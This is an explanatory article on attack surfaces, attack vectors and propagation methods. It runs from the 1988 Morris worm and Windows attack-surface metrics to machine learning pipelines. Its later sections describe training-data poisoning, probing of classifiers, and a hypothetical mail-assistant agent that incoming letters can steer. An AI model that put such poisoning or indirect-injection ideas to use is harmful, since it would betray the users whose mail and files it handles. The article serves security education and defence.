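# Attack vectors, attack surfaces and propagation methods in machine learning systems

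## What do attack surface, attack vector and propagation method mean?

In computer security, the attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can send data into it, get data out of it or alter it. An attack vector is the route by which an attack reaches its target through one or more of those points. A propagation method is the way a compromise spreads from one system to another. In an office network, the attack surface includes the mail server and every employee's inbox. A message with a malicious attachment is one vector. If the attachment then mails itself to everyone in the victim's address book, self-mailing is its propagation method.

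Security engineers developed these terms for conventional software, which people write line by line. Researchers now apply them to machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes largely from a training procedure that fits a very large set of numbers to example data. The terms fit these systems awkwardly because the training data, the numbers and ordinary text can each carry an attack.

### Assets, flaws and attackers

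An asset is something worth protecting. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) limits the term to system resources that a security policy requires someone to protect, that a countermeasure aims to protect, or that the system needs for its mission. These definitions are one expert's recommendations. The glossary appeared in the document series of the Internet's standards body, which has taken no position on them. *Explore Terms*, the online glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts people, buildings, relationships and reputation as assets. This wider sense is more useful for software that writes letters in somebody's name.

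Security practitioners usually sort the harms an attacker can do to an asset by which security goal fails. Confidentiality holds when information reaches only authorized users, processes and devices. Integrity holds when nobody has modified or destroyed the information or the system without authorization. Availability holds when the asset is accessible and usable whenever someone needs it. For example, a stranger's reading a mailbox breaks its confidentiality, editing the stored messages breaks its integrity, and filling it until no more mail fits breaks its availability. Shirey also separates passive attacks, which gather information without changing the system, from active attacks, which alter the system or its operation.

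A vulnerability is a weakness that makes such harm possible. Shirey says vulnerabilities can lie in a system's design, its implementation, or the way people operate and manage it. He adds that most systems have some and remain usable, because a weakness may be very hard to exploit or may offer an attacker too little benefit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from its own publications and related ones, and its *vulnerability* page has more than fifteen. They range from an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" to "the inability to withstand adversity". The choice between the narrow and broad definitions rarely matters for a mail server, but it matters a good deal for a trained model, which can misbehave even when its software contains no mistake. NIST declines to call the definitions in its *Glossary* "official" or "preferred", apart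 from some that come directly from US law and presidential directives.

IEEE's explainer *Exploit* defines an exploit as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability to cause unintended behaviour. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm once the exploit has worked. The word comes from transport, and network engineers still use it for the data carried in any transmission, harmful or not. The CyberWire's glossary entry *payload* gives both senses.

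Whether any of this amounts to a danger depends on who might attack. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence, so a full threat model also records existing protections. A system can be safe under one threat model and vulnerable under another. For example, a firewall at the edge of an office network gives some protection against an outsider, who has no authorized access, but very little against an insider, who in Shirey's definition has legitimate access and uses it in a way that whoever granted it did not approve.

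### Surface, vector, propagation

NIST's *attack surface*, taken from the institute's catalogue of security controls, defines the term as all the boundary points at which somebody could attempt to break in, cause an effect or take data out. The boundary may be that of a whole system, a single component or an environment. A point counts even if no attack there has ever succeeded, so a mail server that listens for connections is part of the attack surface even if its software is flawless. Points where data can leave count as well as points of entry. The definition assumes that someone can identify the system's boundary. CISA refers to "ways" of entering rather than points, and IBM's *What is an attack vector?* defines the surface as the sum of an organization's vectors and vulnerabilities.

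The word "vector" comes from biology. Epidemiologists use it for an organism that carries a disease from one host to another, as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. The word was attractive in security because it separates the carrier from what it carries. A bed net, for example, stops the mosquito without doing anything to the parasite. But an attack vector is usually a route into one target, and an attacker may use it only once. A mosquito's movement from host to host is closer to what security people mean by propagation.

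An attack vector need not involve code. IBM's examples include insiders, compromised suppliers and "social engineering", which means deceiving people. For example, a phone call that tricks an employee into reading out a password is a vector. The route to the victim can also pass through a third party. Shirey distinguishes a direct attack, in which the attacker addresses the victim, from an indirect one, in which the attacker sends something to a third party whose response does the damage.

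Many attacks have no propagation method. A thief who copies one database and leaves has used a vector and delivered a payload, and the matter ends there. Where a compromise does spread, the two classic cases are the virus and the worm, and Shirey separates them by how they do it. A virus inserts a copy of itself into another program and stays inert until someone runs that program. A worm runs by itself and puts complete working copies of itself onto other machines on a network. (Finer classifications exist, for worms especially.)

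### The Internet worm of 1988

The Morris worm, named after its author, illustrates all of these terms. It started running on one or more machines connected to the Internet at around 6 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November 1988. It infected thousands of computers and disrupted work and connections for many days. Within weeks, *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) explained how it worked, using three separately reverse-engineered versions of the code.

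It targeted Sun 3 and VAX computers running variants of Berkeley UNIX. These machines deliberately offered services to anyone on the network. One service, finger, answered remote questions about a machine's users, such as a person's full name or whether they were logged in. Another, sendmail, waited for other machines to connect and deliver mail. Both services were part of the attack surface.

The worm had more than one vector. It attacked finger with a buffer overrun. The service read incoming text into a fixed-size block of memory using a standard library routine that never checked the text's length, so a carefully calculated, overlong request could take control of the program. It attacked sendmail through a debugging option that let the program accept a set of commands in place of a recipient's address. The option was a convenience for testers, but many vendors and administrators had left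 it on. The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX machines kept every user's password in scrambled form in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so the worm could scramble likely guesses itself and compare the results, without using any system function that might have detected the failures.

These weaknesses fit Shirey's three places fairly well. The unchecked read was a fault of implementation, and the only one of the three that was a bug in the everyday sense. The debugging option was a fault of operation and management, and the readable password file was a fault of design.

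The worm had almost no payload. It wrote files only to transfer itself, and it sent nothing out of infected machines except copies of itself. Spafford concluded that if only one version was in circulation, it "was benign in intent". The damage came from repeated infections, which added running processes until some computers could do no other work or failed when they ran out of space. Of the three security goals, availability suffered most, as a side effect of propagation. People disagreed about whether to call the program destructive, and some preferred "virus" because they took worms to be harmless. Spafford argued that a program should be named for its behaviour because intent and effect are sometimes hard to judge. By that test it was a worm, because it ran by itself and put fully working copies of itself on other machines.

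Each of these elements could have been different without changing the others. The payload is the easiest to change. The 1988 worm could have erased files while entering and spreading in the same way, and administrators feared it would as they looked for a cure. By contrast, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built worms between 1979 and 1981 that moved between machines to do useful work, although a few got out of control during tests.

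The first defenses against the worm show the difference between an attack vector and a propagation method. Less than twelve hours after the worm appeared, a group at Berkeley published a preliminary patch for sendmail and suggested that administrators rename the C compiler and the loader, the tools that turn source code into a running program. The patch closed one vector. Renaming the tools did not close the holes in finger or sendmail, but it kept a copy of the worm from using those tools to establish itself on a machine it had reached. An intruder with no interest in spreading could still have used the finger bug by hand on a single machine.

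An attack surface and an attack vector can also change separately. Berkeley's next release of sendmail shipped with the debugging option off, which removed the vector but left the service listening as before. Once the worm had drawn attention to sendmail, people found other flaws in it, each a possible new vector through the same point. A site that switched off finger would have reduced its surface but still been exposed to the worm's other vectors. Buffer overflows remained a general kind of vector after the particular one in finger was gone, and Blaster, a worm that struck Windows machines in 2003, also got in through one. IEEE's *Malware* makes the same distinction for malicious software as a whole, whose kinds "differ substantially in how they propagate, what they do once installed", and how hard they are to detect and remove.

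### Making and running a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The code that does the arithmetic is fairly short, and much the same code can run many different models. Models differ mostly in their weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, used in the arithmetic.

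To produce the weights, developers first collect web pages, books, code, conversations written by paid writers, and increasingly text from other models. Automatic filters discard some of this data, and people read only a small fraction of it.

Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a passage from the collection, has the model predict each next token, and compares the prediction with the token that really came next. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little that way. In symbols, each step is

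$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each weight, averaged over a batch of examples) and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The examples enter only through $g$, so whoever influences the examples influences the weights. After an enormous number of such steps the model predicts text well, and in the process it has picked up grammar, facts and habits of style. Nobody wrote these down as rules, and engineers generally cannot point to the weights that hold a given habit the way they could point to a line of code.

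Fine-tuning continues training a model's existing weights on a much smaller set of examples than the original training used, so that the model follows instructions, declines certain requests or adopts the style of a particular profession. The original developer does this before release. If the developer then publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it further.

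Inference is the use of the finished model, normally with the weights held fixed. The surrounding software gives the model a text called the prompt, picks the next token according to the probabilities the model returns, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In a commercial product, the user's question is often a small part of the prompt and usually follows the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. Many products add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages related to the question in a collection of documents and pastes them into the prompt, so the model can use material that was never in its training data. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, regardless of who wrote each part.

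Tools let a language model's output trigger actions. In the prompt, the developer describes the available functions, such as "search the calendar", and a format for requesting them. When the output contains a request in that format, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A language model with tools is called an agent.

### The mail assistant

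Suppose a small company sells a mail assistant. Training a model from scratch costs far too much, so the company downloaded an open-weight model from a public website and fine-tuned it on a public collection of business letters and replies. It then connected the model to tools that read the customer's mail, search the customer's files and send replies.

A customer types, "Answer whoever asked about the March invoice." The software puts that sentence into a prompt with the company's instructions and the list of tools. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds to the prompt the messages it finds, which people outside the company wrote. The model then outputs a request to search the files, and that search returns the invoice. Finally, the model writes a reply and outputs a request to send it, and the message goes out under the customer's name.

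The assets here are the mailbox, the files and the customer's reputation with everyone who gets a reply. One threat model might describe an attacker who wants a copy of a private file, knows the customer's address and can only send mail. Another might describe someone who contributed a few hundred letters to the public collection long before the company existed and doesn't know who its customers are.

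In the older vocabulary, a system is separate from the data that enters it, and a vulnerability is mostly a flaw in code or configuration that an engineer can find and repair. Strangers' letters are already part of the mail assistant because they shaped its weights, and a new letter can change what the assistant does next even when all its code works as intended.

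## How has computer security tried to make these terms precise?

In early 2003, product teams at Microsoft wanted to know how much more secure their next version was than the one on sale. Michael Howard, a program manager in a security group there, put this question to many respected academics and concluded that nobody in the industry knew even how to define the answer. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) proposed measuring something easier, the number of features a product offers an attacker, whether or not any of them has a flaw. He called this quantity "attackability" and compared software to banks, which robbers will always try even though not every bank has a weakness they can use.

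He preferred measuring exposure to counting flaws because nobody can count flaws that haven't been found. An attacker can't exploit a flaw in a feature that isn't running, so switching off a little-used feature protects customers even from flaws discovered years later. A flaw in a feature that runs by default puts every customer at risk.

### Counting features in Windows

To decide what to count, Howard reviewed old vulnerabilities and identified the Windows feature each attack had used. He called these features "root attack vectors" and listed 17. They include open sockets (network addresses at which a program waits for data), background services, services that run under SYSTEM (an account with administrator powers), enabled guest accounts, and files that anybody can change. Each has a weight from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one.

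Later that year Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, published the weights and wrote the calculation as a sum:

$\text{surface} = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{i} \omega(\tau_i)$

Here $\tau$ runs over the types of feature, $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th feature of that type on the machine, and $\omega$ is its weight. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, another way for programs to exchange data, adds only 0.8 because outsiders generally can't reach one over the Internet. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator powers, for a maximum of 2.1. An entry in the Windows settings database that anyone can change adds 0.4. A machine with three open sockets, one service that starts by default with administrator powers, and one such entry would score 3.0 + 2.1 + 0.4 = 5.5. If its owner closed a socket and moved the service to an ordinary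 account, the score would fall to 3.6.

Howard's original 17 features gave these totals, from the most exposed version to the least:

| Version of Windows | Score |
|---|---|
| NT 4 with Service Pack 6a and Option Pack | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| NT 4 with Service Pack 6a | 316.9 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows Server 2003 with web server | 188.8 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Windows XP with firewall on | 124.4 |

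Windows Server 2003 scored about half as much as Windows 2000. Microsoft's web server accounts for much of the variation. The Option Pack, which included the web server, raised NT 4's score by 281 points, but the web server added only about 15 points to Server 2003's. Windows 2000 shipped with the web server already on, which is presumably why it scored worse than NT 4 without the Option Pack.

Howard and colleagues offer some evidence that the score is a guide to real attacks. Code Red and Nimda, two worms that spread in 2001, put NT 4 machines at far greater risk if the web server was on them. Many Windows 2000 users whose machines were infected, including one of the paper's three authors, did not know they were running a web server. Microsoft also published "lockdown" checklists for administrators. On an enlarged list of 20 features, following the NT 4 checklist cut the score from 598.3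 to 395.4, and Code Red did not affect machines locked down this way. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Howard based his list on old vulnerabilities in the same product after both worms had spread, so the list ought to fit them. Scoring systems first and then waiting for attacks would be a better test, and Howard and colleagues say it was too early to conclude anything about Server 2003.

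They also criticize the total itself. Adding sockets to accounts mixes units, so the sum, they say, does not "type check". If the two features carry equal weight, a system with ten open sockets and no guest accounts gets the same total as one with ten guest accounts and no open sockets, although the two are open to quite different attacks. They recommend comparing two versions of the same system feature by feature, and they call it "a big mistake" to score Windows against Linux, where both the features and the threat models differ. A score also applies only to one configuration. If Server 2003 scores low because Microsoft turned features off, its advantage shrinks each time an owner turns one back on.

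Howard worried that a vendor could cheat by routing many functions through a single socket. This lowers the socket count, but an attacker can still reach every function.

Howard soon widened his definition. In his 2004 magazine article *Attack Surface*, it covers the code, interfaces, services, protocols and practices available to all users, with most attention to what someone can reach without logging in. Developers can therefore reduce a surface by turning a feature off, requiring a password to use it, or opening it only to machines on the same local network. Howard's example is PCT, an old encryption protocol that few people still used. Microsoft had disabled it in Windows Server 2003, so when a flaw was found in it in 2004, default installations were safe even though the faulty code was on the disk. Windows 2000 web servers that offered encrypted connections had PCT switched on, and their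 owners needed the patch urgently.

### Entry points, exit points and a triple of sets

Howard's list works for Windows because the history of attacks on Windows was known, but a new mail server has no such history. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a definition that an analyst could apply to any program by looking at how data moves through it. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007), Manadhata, Tan and colleagues call the earlier measurements of Windows, and their own measurements of Linux, ad hoc. Manadhata and Wing gave the theory its full mathematical form in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011).

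The model starts by fixing the surroundings of a system $s$, which it writes as

$E_s = \langle U, D, T \rangle$

$U$ is a user, who acts as the attacker. $D$ is a store of data such as files, cookies and database records, and $T$ is the set of all other systems that might communicate with $s$. The system $s$ consists of methods, also called functions, which are named pieces of code that take in data and return a result.

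A method is a direct entry point if it receives data directly from the system's environment. This can happen when the attacker or another system calls the method and passes it data, when the method reads from the data store, or when it calls another system and receives a result. In the finger service of 1988, the code that read a request from the network was a direct entry point.

An indirect entry point is a method that receives outside data from another method of the same system. Suppose one method of a web server receives a user's login details and passes them to a method in the authentication module. The second method never touches the network, but it is an indirect entry point because it works on data that an attacker can choose. Any later method that receives the data is also an indirect entry point.

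Exit points are defined the same way, but for data leaving the system. A method that writes to a log file is a direct exit point, and a method that passes data to the first method for writing is an indirect one. A method can be both an entry point and an exit point.

The model's other two kinds of resource are channels and untrusted data items. Channels are the means by which anyone outside communicates with the system, such as a mail server's open socket. Untrusted data items are stored data that persist between runs of the program and that the system's direct entry points read or its direct exit points write. Manadhata and colleagues give a mail server's configuration files as an example. An attacker who can alter such a file can send data into the server without connecting to it. The model doesn't separately count data that does not persist, such as a string typed into a login prompt,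 because that data can only arrive through an entry point the model already includes.

The attack surface is then a triple of sets,

$\langle M, C, I \rangle$

in which $M$ holds the entry and exit points, $C$ the channels and $I$ the untrusted data items. The word "untrusted" covers a lot here. A configuration file belongs to $I$ even if only the administrator can change it, and the difficulty of changing it enters the calculation only at the next step.

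That step is weighting. A method that runs with full administrator powers ("root", on UNIX) is a more attractive target than one that runs with few, so simply counting the members of each set would mislead. Manadhata and colleagues give each resource $r$ a ratio:

$\mathrm{der}(r) = \dfrac{\text{damage potential of } r}{\text{effort needed to use } r}$

A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, since an attacker who takes over a method gains whatever powers it has. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, since a raw network socket lets an attacker send any bytes, while stricter protocols limit what can pass. A data item's damage potential depends on its type, since a file can contain executable code, unlike a Windows registry entry. Effort means only the access rights an attacker must first acquire, not the attacker's skill, money or patience.

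The measurement is again a triple, one total for each set:

$\Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} \mathrm{der}(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{der}(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} \mathrm{der}(d) \Big\rangle$

Keeping three totals avoids some of the trouble with mixed units in Howard's sum, but methods that attackers could use in very different ways still go into one number.

An analyst has to assign numbers to "root" and "needs a login", and the choice can decide the result. For example, suppose that server A has four methods that run as root and server B has ten that run with ordinary powers. All of the methods require a login, and the effort for a login is set at 3. If root counts as 5 and ordinary powers as 3, A scores $4 \times 5/3 \approx 6.7$ and B scores $10 \times 3/3 = 10$, so A looks safer. If root counts as 10 instead, A scores about 13.3 and B looks safer, though neither server has changed. Manadhata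 and colleagues studied how the chosen values affect the result and drew up guidelines for choosing them.

### What the theorem proves

The 2011 model also includes a theorem that, roughly, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. For the theorem, Manadhata and Wing treat each system as an input/output automaton, a mathematical machine with a set of states and a set of actions that move it between them. Each action is an input from the system's surroundings, an output to them, or internal. A potential attack is a sequence of actions in which the attacker sends data into the system or gets data out of it.

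Suppose two systems operate in the same environment and differ only in their attack surfaces, with system A's surface containing everything in system B's and something more. Any potential attack on B uses entry points, exit points, channels or data items that A also has, so an attacker could carry out the same sequence of actions against A. A may also allow attacks that B does not.

The theorem is modest because it applies only when one attack surface contains the other. If a developer removes a feature and changes nothing else, the theorem gives a sound reason to expect no new attacks. It does not apply to two mail servers written by different programmers when neither surface contains the other. Comparing them relies entirely on the numerical totals, which depend on the choices made in calculating them. The theorem also concerns only potential attacks, and a sequence of actions can count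 as a potential attack without doing any harm.

### Measuring two mail servers

Manadhata and colleagues applied the method to two open-source IMAP servers (IMAP is a protocol that mail programs use to read messages stored on a server) and two file-transfer programs. They intended the metric to help administrators choose among programs that do the same job.

The researchers analyzed both the source code and the running programs. The programs were written in C, and C programs normally get outside data by calling one of a known set of library functions. The researchers listed those functions, searched each code base for methods that called them, and recorded those methods as direct entry points. They found the direct exit points the same way, using a list of output functions. They then monitored the running programs to find the open channels and the stored data in use. For each resource, they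 also recorded its privileges or type and the access rights an attacker would need to use it. Each server ended up with separate totals for methods, channels and data. One server can do better than another on methods but worse on channels, so the administrator has to decide which matters more.

Indirect entry points were the hard part of the measurement. Finding them automatically requires a tool that follows a particular piece of data from method to method through the source, and the researchers could not find one. For the mail servers they identified only the indirect entry points reachable from the program's main method, and for the file-transfer programs they identified none. They call their own figures "under-approximations". The gap matters because of the trick Howard worried about, in which a program reads all its input in one place and passes it to a hundred other methods. Such a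 program has very few direct entry points. The formal model counts the other hundred methods, but the measurement could miss most of them and make the program look better than it is.

Another limit is that the calculation treats every method on the surface as though an attacker could exploit it, so a careful, well-tested method adds exactly as much as a careless one with the same privilege and access rights. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge this. They take a large measurement to mean that an attacker could probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage, not that the system has many vulnerabilities. Because most code contains some flaws, they think it prudent to choose the smaller surface. That would be reasonable if the two programs were of similar quality, but not if the one with the smaller surface were much worse written. The measurement also leaves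 out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from something like the time a computation takes, because the attacker doesn't send or receive data in the ordinary way.

To validate the steps in their method, the researchers surveyed twenty expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. This can show that it is sensible to weigh privilege and access rights, but testing whether attackers break into systems with higher totals more often would require a record of break-ins.

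### What people mean by "attack surface"

The phrase "attack surface" spread much faster than any of these definitions. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, searched five literature databases for security papers containing it and, after screening, had 644 to read. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition, 86 cited one, 48 gave their own, and 51 proved irrelevant. Excluding those 51, the share with no definition or citation is 77%. The last search was in mid-2016, so the figures cover roughly the first decade and a half of the term's use in security.

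Theisen and colleagues speak of 48 definitions, but many of them overlap. They took the 19 defining papers that somebody had cited and sorted them into six themes. The differences show up when one asks what each theme makes of a network service with no flaws in its code:

| Theme | What makes up the surface | Does a flawless, reachable service count? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The system's methods, channels and data | Yes |
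| Adversaries | The ways an attacker could get in and do damage | Only if some attack on it is feasible |
| Flows | The paths that data and control can take | Yes, for users who can reach it |
| Features | A list of specific features, such as open ports | Yes, as one more item |
| Barriers | The obstacles an attacker must overcome | No, though a firewall in front of it does |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that outsiders can get at | No |

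Under the last theme, reachable vulnerabilities, a system with no vulnerabilities has no attack surface, as Theisen and colleagues point out. That would have been useless to Howard, who wanted a number that didn't depend on knowing the flaws. Nobody can measure the surface if it includes undiscovered vulnerabilities, but if it includes only known ones, a product that no researcher has examined has no attack surface, and its surface grows as people find flaws in it. This definition does reflect repairs. For example, when administrators patched sendmail in 1988, its surface shrank in this sense but stayed the same size in the sense of Methods, since the service kept listening.

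Only one of the 19 papers belongs to the theme of Barriers, which seems to reverse the idea of an attack surface by counting what keeps an attacker out. The theme comes from a scheme for scoring software weaknesses that lists the privileges an attacker needs and the strength of the login check under "attack surface". In the theme of Flows, the size of the surface depends on who the attacker is. A visitor without an account can reach less of a website than a logged-in customer, so the same site has a different surface under each threat model.

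Some of the variety is only in wording, however. Five of the 19 papers contain an identical sentence describing the attack surface as all the ways an attacker could get in and perhaps do harm. The 2007 report by Manadhata and colleagues is one of them, so it falls under Adversaries, even though its formal definition, a triple of methods, channels and data, clearly fits Methods. Other papers by Manadhata and Wing fall under Methods. The sorting evidently depended on which sentence in a paper looked most like a definition.

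Theisen and colleagues treat the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as canonical. It describes an attack surface by the things an attacker can target or use, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights in force. But Theisen and colleagues don't expect everyone to adopt it, and they advise authors to pick whichever theme fits their field and cite it.

### What people mean by "attack vector"

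Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for "attack vector", which has at least as many meanings. Howard and his co-authors use the term for features that are "likely opportunities of attack", so an open socket is a vector even when no attacker connects to it. A vector in this sense is almost the same as a point on the attack surface, and the surface is the weighted sum of the vectors.

More often, "vector" means a route, as in IBM's usage, or a technique, and the two are easy to confuse. Howard and colleagues discuss a flaw that Microsoft announced in February 2002, in the part of Windows that displays web pages. The code was written as if no object embedded in a page would be longer than 512 bytes, and an attacker who embedded a longer one could make the machine run code hidden inside it. In one attack the victim had to visit a web page, and in another the victim had only to open or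 preview an email containing the same kind of page. The mail program only passed the page to the faulty code, though people usually thought the mail program was the target. If a vector is a route, the two attacks used different vectors. A sidebar in Howard's 2004 article calls buffer overruns "one of the most common vectors of attack against software", and by that usage both attacks used the same vector.

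Yet another sense comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with which software vendors and public agencies rate how serious a vulnerability is. Attack vector is one of the items in the rating, and it records how remote an attacker can be. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a page from a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, has the wording. There are four possible values:

- Network: the attacker can be several network hops away, up to anywhere on the Internet.
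- Adjacent: the attacker must be nearby in some sense, for instance within Bluetooth range or on the same local network.
- Local: the flawed software is not open to the network, and the attacker works through an account on the machine or gets a legitimate user to do something.
- Physical: the attacker must touch the device, like someone who tampers with a laptop left in a hotel room.

Severity rises with the distance from which an attack is possible, on the reasoning that more people could attack a machine from across the Internet than could walk up to it. Earlier versions called the item "access vector". It began with two values, local and remote, then gained a middle one for adjacent networks, and later separated physical access from local.

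On this scale, the hole in finger that the Morris worm used would rate as Network. The password file weakness would rate as Local, because only a program already on the machine could read the file.

The CVSS attack vector rating describes a flaw and the conditions for exploiting it, which can differ from the route an attack takes. If someone on another continent logs in to a computer by remote terminal and then exploits a flaw there, the rating is Local. It is also Local if an attacker emails a malicious document to a stranger and persuades them to open it, provided the flaw is in a word processor that doesn't listen to the network. In everyday speech, the vector for the malicious document is email. A security team therefore can't sort its CVSS records by attack vector to find out how much danger arrives by email.

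### Which sense suits which job

A company that ships successive versions of one product can use Howard's feature list well if it compares the list line by line and ignores the total. In his 2004 article, Howard imagines a team that records three TCP ports and one UDP port (two kinds of network connection) at the start of development, and finds two of each a month later. The TCP line has improved and the UDP line has got worse, so the team has to explain which feature opened the new UDP port and whether it should be on by default, which is useful even if the team never assigns weights to the features.

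The model of entry points, channels and data items is better for an administrator choosing between two similar programs, who needs a measure that doesn't depend on one vendor's history. It also suits a developer deciding what to cut, though the theorem really covers only the developer's case. Both need the source code, or somebody who has it.

Reachable vulnerabilities are the right thing to count when deciding which of several hundred known flaws to patch this week, and exposure in general is of little help. The CVSS Attack Vector value gives a quick, crude estimate of how many people could reach each vulnerability.

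The route sense of "attack vector" is the one needed for reconstructing an incident or placing a defence before a patch exists. An administrator facing the 512-byte flaw of 2002 could have used a CVSS value to judge roughly how far away an attacker could be, and a feature list to see what was switched on. But to protect the office until a patch was available, the administrator also had to know that the same malicious page could arrive through a website or by email, because blocking only one route would have left the other open.

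## What is the attack surface of a machine learning system?

The points that make up an attack surface depend on which boundary is chosen, and NIST's definition covers the boundary of a whole system, one component or an environment. For a machine learning system, where the boundary is drawn determines whether the training data, the people who selected it and the website that hosted the weights are part of the system or its surroundings. Researchers have drawn it in different places since 2006, depending on which part of the system they were studying.

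### Attacks on a learner

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses a running example of a network intrusion detection system, which classifies each event in network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. Traditionally, an expert wrote the rules for such a system. A learning system instead derives its rule from labelled examples of both kinds of traffic, so an attacker can also target the rule itself. The paper therefore uses "attack" only for attacks on the learner, and "intrusion" for attacks on the computers that the learner guards.

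They sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and gathers information about the learner by probing it or analysing it offline.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one data point or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a very general class of them. There are degrees in between.
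- Security violation: in an integrity attack, intrusions pass as normal traffic. In an availability attack, the learner makes so many errors of both kinds that it becomes useless.

An attacker who corrupts the training data so that the system misses one particular exploit carries out a causative, targeted integrity attack. If the corrupted data instead makes the system reject legitimate web connections, the attack is a causative availability attack, and the attacker may hope that the administrator will switch the system off.

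Only the influence axis concerns where the attacker touches the system, and it has just two values. Barreno and colleagues also leave out the software that turns network traffic into the learner's data points, so they draw the system's boundary tightly around the learner.

Attackers pay attention to a system's output. If a system answers "Request denied", an attacker can send repeated probes to map which inputs get through. This might take a huge number of probes for someone who doesn't know what kind of rule the system uses, but only a few for someone who knows the learning algorithm. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the refusal leaves the system through an exit point.

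Barreno and colleagues also warn that when many organizations share a classifier, an attacker with access to one copy can check in advance that an intrusion will get past all the others. This testing need not touch anything the victim owns, so a list of points on the victim's boundary would not include it. The mail assistant is exposed to the same kind of testing because anyone can download the open-weight model behind it, although the company's fine-tuning makes the public copy an imperfect substitute.

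### Following the data

Ten years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave "attack surface" a meaning specific to machine learning in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for papers that organize a field's existing results). Work on the subject was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, and few people had tried to give these fields a common vocabulary. Papernot and colleagues wanted a threat model for the entire data pipeline, in which the learning algorithm is one component.

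The attack surface of a machine learning system consists of the places in its pipeline where an attacker can interfere. At inference, the system collects input from sensors or stored data, processes it digitally, runs the model on it, and passes the output to a user or another system that acts on it. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera records an image, software extracts the pixels, the model outputs "stop sign" and the car stops. An attacker can manipulate the collection or processing of the data, corrupt the model, or tamper with the output. Papernot and colleagues treat the collection and validation of training data as another attack surface.

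This boundary includes attacks that the 2006 scheme does not cover. For example, if an attacker alters the message between the model and the brakes, the model has still worked correctly, and the attacker has neither influenced its training nor learned anything about it.

Papernot and colleagues introduce vectors through the attacker's capabilities, meaning the actions and information available to the attacker. They write that capabilities indicate "the attack vectors one may use on a threat surface", using "threat surface" to mean the same thing as "attack surface". Their example is again a system that detects network attacks. An insider may have access to the model itself, while an eavesdropper has only recordings of the traffic. The insider is the stronger attacker, but the surface is the same for both. This agrees with Manadhata and Wing, who also account for difficulty of access separately.

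An attacker can gain the same capability by several routes, so knowing the capability is not enough to identify the route. For example, someone who can change some of the training data might have contributed to a public collection, bribed an employee who labels examples, or broken into the server that stores them. A defence against one of these routes does little against the others.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

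Defining the attack surface by the pipeline suits engineers, because they can follow the data through the system and ask at each step who could interfere. This definition works less well for anything outside the pipeline.

Another way to map the attack surface is to start from the assets and ask how an attacker could reach each one. Papernot and colleagues do this when they define confidentiality with respect to the model, which may be valuable intellectual property, and the training data, which may include patients' records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of these attacks, likewise separates attacks on data privacy from attacks on model privacy.

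In machine learning, information from one asset can end up in another. Cryptographic methods can keep the training data secret throughout training, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that people who only use the finished model may be able to extract information about that data from its answers. A hospital that guarded its database perfectly could still leak some patient records through a model trained on them. An inventory by asset is therefore useful for finding exit points, provided that it accounts for the traces of training data that the weights may contain.

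Defined most broadly, the attack surface of a machine learning system covers the whole deployed system, including its software and the people who run it. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) urged this view on NIST in January 2020, in response to NIST's request for public comment on its draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), which summarized the academic literature. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos wrote that a deployed system has a broader attack surface than researchers consider.

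Part of their argument is a count of datasets. The draft dealt with training data and test data, but SEI lists six sets that a working system uses:

- raw data, as the sensors collect it
- training data, which people have cleaned, filtered and labelled
- a first set of test data, for checking that the model generalizes
- a second set of test data, for checking the software in which developers have embedded the model
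- operational data, on which the deployed model does its job
- benchmark data, for checking that the deployed system still works as intended

An attacker can alter the benchmark data without touching the model or anything it learns from. This could make a healthy model appear to be failing, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model appear healthy, so that its owner keeps trusting bad results. SEI notes that the draft had a category for the first attack but no label for the second. Attackers can also target the sensors, the data-processing software, the monitoring tools, and the steps in which people clean data or build and check the model.

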